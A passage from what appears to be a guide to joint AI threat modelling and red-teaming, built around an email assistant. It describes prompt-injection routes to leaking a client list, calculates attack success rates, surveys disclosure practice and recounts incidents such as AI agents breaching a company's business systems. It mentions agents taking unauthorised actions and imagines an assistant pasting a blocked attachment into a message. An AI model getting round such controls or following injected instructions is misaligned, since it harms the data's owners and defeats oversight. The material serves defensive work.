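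ML researchers should help draw the threat model diagrams. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* tested a type of diagram that engineers already use to analyse accidents. Graduate students with no experience of security modelling did about as well as security experts when the system was familiar and the task was well defined.

### Three ways to leak a client list

The same loss can come from any of the three sources. A stranger might hide an instruction in an email that makes the assistant send them the company's client list. An employee about to join a competitor might ask the assistant to collect the clients' details and send them to a private address. Or the assistant might pick the wrong Maria from the address book and send her the list.

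The team should consider the sources separately because they need different controls. A filter that removes hidden instructions would not stop the departing employee. A screen that shows the recipient's address and asks for approval might prevent records from going to the wrong Maria, but the departing employee would approve the theft. Limiting how many client records the assistant can send in a day would reduce the damage in every case.

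After a real leak, staff may not know at first whether a fault or an attack caused it. BSI advises considering both possibilities until the evidence shows which it was. Doing so might have shortened the trouble at Maroochy.

### Whether a model can be an insider threat

Security specialists already plan for insiders, people who have legitimate access and use it to do harm. They disagree with some ML researchers, and with one another, about whether treating a model as an insider is a good way to think about its unintended behaviour.

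The comparison works well for access. The assistant can read an employee's whole mailbox and send messages in the employee's name, as a human secretary could. For insiders, BSI recommends giving people only the access they need, monitoring what they do and using tools that limit the loss of data. All three measures apply to the assistant, and they work whether it has followed a hidden instruction or made a mistake, so the company doesn't have to decide whether a model can have intentions. The safety case that Mylius analysed similarly covers whether the controls would hold even if the agent worked against them.

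The comparison with insiders works badly for motives. BSI defines insiders by their malicious intent, and some measures against them depend on human motives. Managers may notice a grievance or a gambling debt, and most employees are afraid of losing their jobs. A model has no obvious counterpart to any of these. The scale of failure also differs, because 500 copies of the same model may all fall for the same email, while one secretary's dishonesty doesn't make the others dishonest. Someone who expects an insider may also suspect malice when the assistant has only made a mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name.

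Sinha and colleagues draw the parallel with insiders, but they also say that treating software as the adversary differs substantially from existing cybersecurity threat models. Their 2025 judgement that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk is now out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real systems.

Much of the dispute is about what a model does when a control blocks it. A dishonest employee who is blocked from stealing a file may look for another way to take it, which a stuck valve can't do. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a report to a client, and a rule prevents it from attaching the file. If the assistant stops and tells the employee, the team can treat its failures much like accidents. If it pastes the report into the message instead, the team should plan for it as they would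 for an insider, even though it was only completing its task. Testers can find out which it does by blocking it in different ways. Even if it never works around a block, the tests cover only the blocks they tried, so the team should still limit its access.

For this step, then, the team can write down the model's access and its persistence, and leave out its motives.

### Abilities, routes and catalogues of attacks

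The outside attacker in this example can send any number of emails at almost no cost. They can also practise on the same model if its developer sells access, but they can't log in to the company's network. The attack goes from the attacker's email through the mailbox to the model, and from there to the command to send.

A user who wants to misuse the assistant has a simpler route, because the assistant is supposed to follow that user's instructions. The user can keep rephrasing a refused request, but can reach only one mailbox. The model's own mistakes can affect anything the assistant can read and anyone it can write to, and they can happen when the employee is not watching.

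Public catalogues can help the team notice attack routes it has missed. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that also includes case studies and suggested defences. ATLAS groups the techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, from gathering information about the target to doing damage. Security specialists will find this layout familiar because it follows MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer systems.

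ML researchers may prefer the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of a model's life when they happen. The 2025 edition covers prompt injection and attempts to get round a model's restrictions, and discusses the limits of known defences. Both catalogues give the two groups common names for attacks, which avoids some arguments about vocabulary.

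The two catalogues leave out most of what is particular to one company, such as which client list matters, how many emails an attacker would send and whether employees read the approval screen. Both also concentrate on adversaries, so the team won't find mistakes like the wrong Maria in either. And criminals don't necessarily use every technique listed, since some of the case studies in ATLAS describe researchers' exercises.

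The team should list the losses the company could suffer before it opens a catalogue of attack techniques. Otherwise it may spend time on techniques that could never harm the company. Catalogues and system diagrams can then support each other. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System* (2022) suggests such a combination for ships. Analysts would look for threats with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six types of attack, and use the results as input to STPA-Sec.

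### What 1 per cent means

Teams should start ranking threats early. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) found that teams that considered risk from the start identified twice as many high-priority threats as teams that ranked threats at the end. The teams that ranked at the end identified more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early, and overall productivity was about the same. The study covered 15 people in four teams at two automotive organisations, so the result may partly reflect who was in which team.

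For the email assistant, the ranking depends heavily on how the team interprets the attack success rate. Suppose the ML researchers send the assistant test emails containing hidden instructions, and 1 per cent of them make it send the client list.

An ML researcher may see a good result. If the rate was 5 per cent for the previous version, the assistant now resists 99 per cent of the emails and fails a fifth as often as before. A security specialist will ask how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

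1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each email independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends 500 has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker has an even chance after 69 emails. The specialist therefore takes a 1 per cent success rate to mean that the attacker will almost certainly succeed.

Both readings are correct, because the value of the improvement depends on how many emails the attacker can send. Against someone who sends 500, the improvement from 5 to 1 per cent makes almost no difference, because the attacker will very probably succeed either way. Against someone who can send only ten, it cuts the chance of success from 40 per cent to about 10. The researcher's improvement is worth much more if the specialist can block a suspicious sender after a few emails.

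The company could also require employees to approve each message before the assistant sends it. If they approve 5 per cent of the malicious ones, the chance of success per attempt falls to 5 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent. This greatly reduces the risk, but the chance of losing the client list at least once in 500 attempts is still 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent.

These results assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Attempts on a model often aren't independent. Suppose the attacker sends the same email 500 times, and the assistant reacts the same way each time. If 1 per cent of emails like this one work, the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success, the same as if they had sent the email once.

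Between these extremes, the assistant might resist every hidden instruction under nine of its ten possible settings and obey 10 per cent of them under the tenth. The average across the settings is still 1 per cent. If nobody knows which setting the company uses, the attacker's chance is about 10 per cent, because repeated attempts would almost certainly succeed under the tenth setting and would fail under the others. The table assumes that employees decide on each request independently.

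| How the attempts are related | Chance in 500 attempts without approval | Chance with approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 99 per cent | 22 per cent |
| One setting in ten is vulnerable | 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Identical emails always have the same result | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

Requiring approval adds little protection in the last two rows. When the assistant is vulnerable to the attack, it makes so many approval requests that an employee will probably approve at least one. In the vulnerable setting, for example, 500 emails produce about 50 requests.

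The employees' decisions may not be independent either. If 25 of the 500 employees approve everything and the others never make a mistake, the average error rate is still 5 per cent. An attacker who sends all 500 emails to one employee chosen at random then has a 5 per cent chance of success, while an attacker who sends one email to each employee is certain to succeed.

An attacker who learns from each attempt can do better than any of these figures. After one email succeeds, the attacker can send it to other employees, and the success rate may rise well above 1 per cent. The team should record what the 1 per cent refers to, how many attempts it expects and why it thinks they are or aren't independent. If nobody knows, it is more honest to give a range such as "1 to 99 per cent" than a single figure, and the range shows which fact the testers need to find out first.

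The team can then compare the three sources. Suppose the assistant sends 2,000 messages a day and addresses one in 10,000 to the wrong person.

| Rank | Threat | Estimate | Reason for the rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A stranger's hidden instruction makes the assistant send the client list | 22 per cent for 500 independent emails, with approval | The loss is severe, and attempts are cheap |
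| 2 | The assistant writes to the wrong person | About one message every five working days | Most cases do little harm, but they are frequent, and one could expose the client list |
| 3 | A departing employee uses the assistant to steal the client list | Perhaps once a year | The loss is severe, but the employee could steal the list without the assistant |

Someone may reasonably object to the third rank because the assistant could collect in a minute what would take an employee a week. The team could settle this by timing both.

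### Exclusions, disagreements and a date

The team should list each threat it leaves out, why, and who is responsible for it. For example, it might exclude theft of the model from the supplier's servers because the supplier's own security team handles that. Without this list, the ML researchers and the company's security specialists may each assume that the other group has checked the supplier.

The threat model should also record disagreements. Torkildson and colleagues (2018) quote a 1999 warning by Eames and Moffett that a unified analysis might hide the conflicts it is meant to resolve. A threat model that everyone has signed can hide conflicts if its writers removed each sentence that somebody disliked.

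Suppose the security specialists want to stop the assistant from sending anything outside the company. The ML researchers reply that this would make it useless, and that a request to approve every message would soon train employees to click "yes". An entry for this dispute could contain four things:

- **The positions.** Block all outside messages, or require approval only for new recipients.
- **The missing fact.** How often employees wrongly approve a message after a month of use.
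- **The temporary rule.** The assistant may write only to people whom the employee has written to before.
- **The person who decides.** The manager responsible for the assistant, by a stated date.

Without the temporary rule, a dispute favours whichever side benefits from delay. If the company launches the assistant while the two sides are still arguing, the researchers get their way even though the dispute is unresolved.

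Finally, the threat model needs a date for revision. Lisova and colleagues noticed that the joint methods they reviewed paid little attention to frequent security updates, each of which may require reassessing safety. AI models change often too, and a supplier may replace one without changing the assistant's name. It might be sensible to revise the email assistant's threat model every three months, or sooner if the AI model changes, the assistant gets a new permission or someone reports a new kind of attack.

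*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, contains a useful rule for the time between a change and the revision. If a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards were set up to handle, the operator should detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. For example, if a new version of the assistant can open links in emails, the company should switch that ability off until the ML researchers and security specialists have added it to both drawings and looked for new routes to each loss.

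## Agreeing rules for testing, reporting and publication

Testers learn from a threat model what to look for. They also need to know what they may do to a running system, whom to tell when they find a flaw, and when they may publish it. Medical device makers, hackers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a device may go on sale, took about a decade to work out rules on these points. Their experience is probably the closest precedent for AI.

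### Hackers and medical devices

In 2008 researchers showed they could eavesdrop on an implanted heart defibrillator that the FDA had approved. Three years later Jerome Radcliffe, who has diabetes, partly reverse-engineered his own insulin pump. According to CenterWatch's *St. Jude cybersecurity vulnerabilities spark medical device hacking debate*, these events encouraged the FDA to take the lead on device security. In March 2016 a trade newsletter ran the headline *Medical Device Hackers Now Deemed Allies By FDA, Industry*.

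Five months later, the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and in the transmitter that sends data from a patient's home to the doctor. MedSec took its findings to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, rather than to St. Jude. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and then published the flaws. MedSec's pay depended on the profit from that bet. Muddy Waters said that St. Jude would have used a warning to prepare its "messaging" and "sweep this under the rug". St. Jude called the allegations misleading and sued.

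The FDA and the Department of Homeland Security investigated and confirmed that an attacker could hack the devices remotely. St. Jude released a patch in January 2017, and CenterWatch reported at the time that nobody had found evidence of a real attack. Suzanne Schwartz, a senior FDA official, said that the agency would not clear any new St. Jude heart device that used an unpatched transmitter. She also criticised publishing vulnerabilities before a patch exists, because doing so can misinform patients and help attackers.

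Muddy Waters clearly stood to gain from its argument, but the argument had some merit. In April 2017 the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott Laboratories, which had bought St. Jude, criticising the company for not taking proper account of an outside security assessment from 2014. Even so, patients knew for more than four months that their devices had a flaw and no patch.

Telling the maker about a flaw before going public does not guarantee a quick repair. In January 2017 two security researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, told Medtronic about flaws in the equipment that doctors use to adjust pacemakers. The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaws were, and in August 2018 Rios and Butts demonstrated them at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Medtronic stopped the equipment from fetching updates over the internet that October, about 21 months after the first report.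 The FDA had reviewed the evidence by then, and announced that the flaws could let someone change how the equipment or an implant worked. It knew of no patient who had been harmed.

In December 2016, the FDA published non-binding guidance that encouraged medical device makers to work with independent security experts, and those experts to report flaws to the maker or the FDA. As an incentive, a maker could avoid a formal report to the FDA if it told customers about a flaw within 30 days, fixed it within 60 and belonged to a group that shared such information, provided nobody had died or suffered serious harm. *Medical Device Cybersecurity Report Advancing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), which an industry consortium hired the law firm Debevoise to write, urged makers to adopt disclosure policies. Since 2023, American law has required anyone who applies to sell a new internet-connected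 medical device to submit a plan for handling flaws, including coordinated disclosure.

The most visible product of the new relationship is a device lab at DEF CON. Biohacking Village's *Call for Devices* sets out the lab's terms. Hackers who want to test the devices pledge to act in patients' best interest and to report possible flaws to the maker in good faith. Each maker's published disclosure policy applies. The maker's staff answer questions and assess reports on the spot, and volunteers from the FDA and other public bodies help with disclosure.

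Hackers found 42 flaws in devices that ten companies took to DEF CON in 2024, but none in Medtronic's devices, according to Medtronic's *When health tech meets ethical hacking* (2024). This is weak evidence that Medtronic's devices are secure, because its staff had spent a year preparing for a weekend of tests and the company chose which devices to bring. But it brought two products that were not yet on sale in the United States, and a maker can repair a flaw more easily before patients depend on the product.

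### What the regulator achieved and what trust achieved

The FDA's power mattered most when researchers and manufacturers disagreed. In both disputes, the manufacturer played down the flaws, and the FDA reviewed the evidence and supported the researchers on the main point. The agency could also make a repair a condition of sale. But the repairs were not due to the FDA alone, because publicity also put pressure on the companies, and St. Jude was worried about its falling share price.

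Trust led people to do things that a regulator can't easily order. The FDA can require a company to have an address for reports, but it can't make engineers patiently explain an unreleased product to a stranger, and it couldn't have forced hackers to take the pledge. Enforcement alone doesn't explain the change in attitudes that the trade press noticed in early 2016, because the change came before the St. Jude case, the final guidance and the law. Bill Aerts, a former head of device security at Medtronic, told CenterWatch that the St. Jude case had no effect on cooperation within the industry.

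Medical device makers and hackers built trust while the FDA had power over the makers. FDA staff attended DEF CON, and a maker that ignored a hacker's report knew the hacker could take it to them. An AI developer usually doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model, and an outside tester whose report it ignores may have nobody to appeal to. AI collaborations therefore need to put more of their rules in writing.

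### Rules of engagement for an AI test

Critics of AI red teaming complain that companies and outside testers don't trust each other and that nobody has agreed how to report flaws. Sinha and colleagues propose that both sides accept duties that are already normal in cyber red teaming:

| Subject | Duties of the system's owner | Duties of the red team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims | State the scope, the attackers that matter most and the form of the results | Contribute experience to the rules, then follow them and put the owner's goals first |
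| Legal protection | Protect good-faith testing through bug bounties and research exemptions | Test in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
| Disclosure | Have a disclosure policy, and allow publication after a grace period | Report flaws as the policy requires |
| Coordination | Decide who handles coordinated disclosure, and keep the testers informed | Handle it if responsible, and otherwise ask about progress |

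Under the first row, the owner can leave an embarrassing harm out of the test, so testers should at least have the right to publish a list of what the owner excluded.

For the email assistant in the earlier example, the rules would need to cover five matters. The periods and limits below are suggestions.

The rules could define the scope as the assistant, its filters and ten test mailboxes, from 1 to 14 March, because "the assistant" alone is too vague. The model runs on a supplier's servers, and the company can't authorise attacks on computers it doesn't own. It should get the supplier's written permission or exclude the servers. ML researchers used to testing models through a public interface may not realise that testing the servers requires the supplier's permission.

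**Legal protection.** In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. A supplier's terms of use may also forbid prompts that a test requires. The company and the supplier should promise not to sue the testers or close their accounts for anything the rules allow. The promise should also cover honest mistakes, such as when a tester accidentally enters a real mailbox, stops and reports it the same day.

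The rules should set red lines that forbid testers from sending messages to outsiders or copying real client data. Testers may disagree about these limits, because an ML researcher may want to attempt a leak hundreds of times to measure how often it succeeds. Putting a fake client list in a copy of the system solves most of this problem, since the researcher can leak it as often as necessary. The red lines should also protect the testers. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting red-teamers' exposure to disturbing material and offering them support afterwards.

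**Who informs whom.** Testers need a named contact who will answer the phone during the test. They should report a serious flaw within a day, and at once if a real attacker seems to be using it. The company should then tell the supplier, because other customers probably have the same flaw, and confirm to the testers that it has. If nobody responds within two weeks, the testers may take the report to a coordination centre such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University.

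Many security researchers give a company 90 days after reporting a flaw before they publish it, whether or not the company has fixed it. The rules might allow one 30-day extension if the company can show progress, and earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw. An ML researcher with a conference deadline should mention it before the test starts. The company may ask the testers to remove customers' data or details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to veto the conclusions.

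### Flaws that nobody can patch

Setting the publication date by counting from the day of the report is especially important for AI, because some flaws may never be repaired. A programmer can often correct ordinary software in one place, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no single one of them contains the mistake. Training the model to refuse the inputs that testers found may not make it refuse the same requests in different words. Prompt injection is even harder to remove, because the model has no separate channel for commands. If a developer has published a model's weights, which are these numbers, people can keep using their copies even after the developer repairs the original.

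Sinha and colleagues compare such flaws with Spectre and the weaknesses of the Border Gateway Protocol, two problems that persist for different reasons. Spectre arises because processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting work on them early, which can leave traces of secret data. Removing the guessing would make processors much slower. Under the Border Gateway Protocol, each network announces which internet addresses it can reach, and other networks traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them. Networks can now check some announcements, but the protection is incomplete until nearly all networks do so.

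Spectre also shows that a secret is hard to keep when many companies have to share it. Researchers told Intel and other chip makers about the flaw in mid-2017, and the companies planned a joint announcement for 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and guessed the reason, so the news came out on 3 January. A disclosure plan for a widely shared AI flaw should include what everyone will do if the news leaks.

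The comparison is of little use for judging how dangerous an AI flaw is. Exploiting Spectre takes considerable skill, whereas some attacks on language models need only a well-chosen sentence. The timing of fixes may also differ, because developers replace their models every few months. This gives them more chances to correct a flaw than the owners of the internet's routing system have, but also more chances to reintroduce it.

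Because these flaws last, the proposal is to record each class of flaw separately from its instances. Computer security already does this. The CWE list names types of weakness, such as failing to check input, and the CVE list gives a number to each specific flaw in a specific product. For the email assistant, the two records might look like this:

| | Class | Instance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | Assistants obey instructions hidden in material they read | The March version of this assistant sent a fake client list to an outside address |
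| Who needs it | Anyone who builds or buys such an assistant | The company and its supplier |
| What counts as finished | Nothing yet, so the record stays open | The assistant can no longer send files, and a repeat of the test fails |
| When to publish | Immediately, without working examples | After 90 days |

With only one record, people tend to close it when the company has dealt with its own assistant, and everyone else forgets the problem. Or they leave it open because nobody has solved prompt injection, and the company gets no credit for removing the assistant's permission to send files. Separate records also make it easier to publish information about an unrepaired flaw. The volunteer group I Am The Cavalry, which helps run the device lab, noted that researchers may be reluctant to disclose a flaw that the maker can't fix, although the risk of serious harm may also push them to act.

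Researchers often can't tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, because jailbreaks that look different may share a cause and ones that look alike may not. Record keepers would have to revise how they classify jailbreaks as they learn more.

### Safe harbour and reports from outsiders

Rules of engagement protect testers whom a company has invited, but uninvited testers also find many flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies protect researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts. The technical safe harbour matters because a researcher who tests a model for dangerous answers triggers the same automatic filters as someone who wants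 those answers.

One objection is that people who want dangerous answers will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that suspended researchers should be able to appeal. Vetting would keep out some impostors, but also the self-taught hackers who have found many of the flaws in ordinary software. Appeals would serve these hackers better, although they could appeal only after losing access to their accounts.

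Even with legal protection, researchers and developers can disagree about what counts as a flaw. If a chatbot gives poor medical advice, its developer may reply that nobody should use it for medicine. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose that developers state a model's purpose in its documentation, so that others can report departures from that purpose. An independent panel would decide disputed cases. The panel would do part of what the FDA did for St. Jude and Medtronic, but could not stop a sale.

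*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group that included security specialists, adds proposals for a standard report form and a centre that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. A tester with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models could then reach all five with one report, and it matters little to the tester whether a new centre or an existing institution passes it on.

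Companies have begun to reward and authorise some outside testing of their AI systems. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded the content of its models' responses, so it paid nothing for jailbreaks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later offered money for some jailbreaks, at first mainly to testers they had selected. Sinha and colleagues still found in 2025 that leading providers' usage policies often gave good-faith researchers no protection. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Anthropic had a programme that authorised outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. Protection still seems to depend on which company's model a researcher tests and how that company words its policy.

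Better protection for people who report flaws would not make anyone fix those flaws. In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants use other computer systems. Matthews (2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*) reported that fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had named in public, while many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have prompted those five fixes, or the firm may have named only flaws that already had fixes. Either way, many separate groups maintain this software, so a report to Anthropic would not reach them all.

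### A flaw repaired at one company

Models memorise some of the text they learn from, which can include people's names and addresses. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found a way to get ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to release such text. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google's models later had the same one because no one was responsible for the whole class of flaws.

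This disclosure followed most of the rules above. The researchers told the company that could act, waited for an agreed time and then published. But OpenAI had fixed only one instance of the problem. The researchers warned that a model has still memorised its training data after one method of extracting it is blocked. Other developers' models had also memorised training data.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented the repeat at Google. This is only partly convincing, because Google already had the information. Several of the researchers who found the flaw worked at Google DeepMind, and the paper had been public since 2023. More likely, the people who prepared the later models had no duty to test for the flaw, though no public evidence settles the question. A class record would help most if developers had to write down, before each release, whether they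 had tested for each open class and what they found.

### The Cathedral dispute

On 26 October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral said the material they reached included salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

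Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral behaved properly. Cathedral says it worked within Anthropic's disclosure programme and informed both Anthropic and the software vendors, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*. It also says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic says Cathedral broke its bug bounty rules, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Chowdhary reports that Anthropic also complains that Cathedral did not disclose all its testing and exaggerated the importance of the findings for national security.

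Even the 12-hour figure is disputed. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic told the *Washington Post* Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the vendors' products. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the attack. The days of failed attempts are some evidence that Anthropic's own software was well defended, but the successful attack shows that an attacker didn't need to go through it.

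Each side had something to gain from its version. Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. Anthropic was less than four weeks from selling its shares to the public. These interests are a reason to want the facts from someone else, though they don't make either account false.

Without the exact terms and a full record of the test, an outsider can't say who is right. Clearer rules would have removed some of the disagreement, though:

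- Anthropic could authorise tests of its own systems, but the vendors had to speak for theirs. The terms should state whether a tester may follow a route through a vendor's product.
- A tester who reaches salary records could stop at the first proof, such as the name of a file, and report it. "To a minimum" leaves too much to the tester's judgement.
- The report should cover all the tests, including the failures, with the hours spent on each. Anthropic's staff could then compare it with their own logs, since their monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.
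- Both sides could agree in advance on someone to judge how serious the findings are.

Such rules would not have settled everything, because a startup that wants attention can follow them all and still write an alarming press release. A finding can also be true even if the people who made it broke the rules. Anthropic shut off the access the same day, so it evidently thought the routes were worth closing.

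### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, laboratories, cryptographers and governments had to deal with two sets of results found by AI, and they handled each set differently. The first concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. It is a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, and several US post-quantum standards use it.

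Anthropic's model had found a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The company shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, on 16 November and published them on 30 November. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day, the attack on the current standards needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. Against the smallest versions of those standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

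A correct proof could easily have caused a panic. The result shows that as the system gets larger, the difficulty of an attack grows much more slowly than cryptographers had thought. Someone has to know which sizes people actually use to see that the standards are still safe for now. The panel could explain what Anthropic's result meant in practice. CIRG also advised continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level that each application can support and designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly. A day later the security company Trail of Bits published an explanation for engineers, Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), with the same main conclusion.

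Two weeks is a short time for such a review, and the panel expects others to improve the attack soon. Anthropic also chose whom to consult. But the reviewers published under their own group's name and were free to criticise, and other cryptographers could check the mathematics from the first day.

The second set of results was more serious. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December, and that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among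 the companies that joined the call. According to *The Record*, American officials had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid.

These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single vendor could have patched them during a 90-day wait. The only repair is for everyone to switch to other algorithms. The companies therefore published the repair but not the flaw. They could do this because the replacement standards already existed and, according to Anthropic, do not share the weaknesses. For most AI flaws no such replacement exists, so the approach will rarely work for a jailbreak.

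Telling a government first also carries a risk. A government can warn hospitals, banks and allies in an orderly way, but the NSA also spies on other countries' communications and could use such a weakness itself. American officials have a formal process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it. The NSA's public call for a faster change suggests that officials put defence first this time. Outsiders can't check that, or how promptly the two companies reported, as long as the dates are secret.

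Secrecy may not last long either. If two laboratories found such weaknesses independently within a few months, a third could find them without telling anyone. Both companies seem to expect this, since they now intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

CIRG asked AI laboratories to share which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they spent on each, as well as their successes. In the lattice case, Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on the less structured kind of lattice, and the panel took this, together with other results, as meaningful evidence that systems of that kind are secure. The team that tests the email assistant could include a page in its report that lists every failed attack and the hours spent on it.

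## Running a joint red-team exercise

Once machine learning researchers and security specialists have a threat model and rules of engagement, they have to decide who joins the team, what to test, which tests to automate, how to record the results and who must act on them. Most published advice on these choices comes from companies that sell AI products or security services. These companies have a lot of experience, but also a reason to make their own testing look thorough.

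### Who is on the team

*AI red teaming tradecraft*, a 2023 set of Google slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, lists three ingredients for a red team that attacks ML systems: expertise in machine learning, an attacker's mindset, and a model in real use.

Google seems to think AI red-teaming requires less ML expertise than it first thought. Soon after Google announced its AI red team, the team's head, Daniel Fabian, said in a Help Net Security interview, *Google's AI Red Team*, that attacking ML systems required a "very deep and detailed understanding" of the technology. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) say that many attacks don't need a doctorate, and that the most important asset is an attacker's mindset, which most red teams already have. Both statements may be right about different attacks. Sending an assistant a misleading email takes little knowledge of how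 models work, but extracting a model's training data probably takes a lot. Google Cloud published the 2026 article and sells security services, so it has an interest in telling customers that their existing staff can do the work.

The organisers also have to choose between insiders and outsiders. Insiders can start quickly because they know the system. But one person told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers expect them. Outsiders don't have this habit, but they need time to learn the system and legal permission to test it.

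In July 2026 Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, which is meant to involve more outsiders in testing. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests. Microsoft says that finding some of the most serious failures requires knowledge of a subject, language or region that no single company has.

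The gifts are small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that a University of Washington laboratory received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. Microsoft attached no conditions, so the laboratories can study what they like, although a laboratory hoping for another gift may hesitate to criticise the company. For a joint exercise, the network of specialists matters more than the gifts, because its members would work on actual tests.

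Some of the team should come from outside both fields. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming is more social than people who work with benchmarks usually assume, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on law, language, culture and the rest of the conversation. One interviewee, who worked abroad, could not judge whether prompts about cannabis were harmful because the law at home was different. Two others could not say whether a model that recited a pop song's lyrics had failed. Yet 19 of the 22 interviewees studied only single exchanges with a model, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

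Most of these interviewees were academics, so companies may do better. Microsoft's red team, for example, is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. Such experts are most useful if they help define what counts as a failure before the test, because if they only mark the answers, the team may already have asked the wrong questions. They can't replace users, though. Ren and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that psychologists had advised on, yet users were often confused or annoyed when an AI gave them standard psychological questionnaires.

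For the email assistant in the earlier example, the team could add a sales manager who knows which client details would do the most damage if leaked. If everyone proposes the same kind of attack, or nobody can say whether a strange answer matters, the team's expertise is too narrow.

### What the team tests

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed from questioning a plan to finding faults in finished models. They want red teams to examine the model itself and to review the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. For an assistant that can send email by itself, a red team would ask at the first stage whether anyone needs it, and at the last stage what happens to its copies of everyone's mail.

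They make a good case for asking such questions early, since testing a model can't show that the company should never have built the product. But they give no example of the broader kind of exercise finding more, and they admit that methods from cybersecurity may not suit systems whose behaviour varies by chance. One of the three works at Vijil, an AI vendor. A team with two weeks can't examine seven stages properly, so it could spend the first morning checking whether the assistant needs each of its permissions and the rest of the time testing attacks.

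Microsoft's experience supports testing the whole product, not only the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations carried out by the company's red team by October 2024. It recommends starting with the harm a product could do and working backwards to the ways it might happen. In one operation, the team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component, through which an attacker might have reached internal systems. Tests of the model alone would have missed this flaw, which the developers fixed by updating the component and cutting it off from the network. In another operation, the team played users in distress, a case where a software scan would have found nothing wrong.

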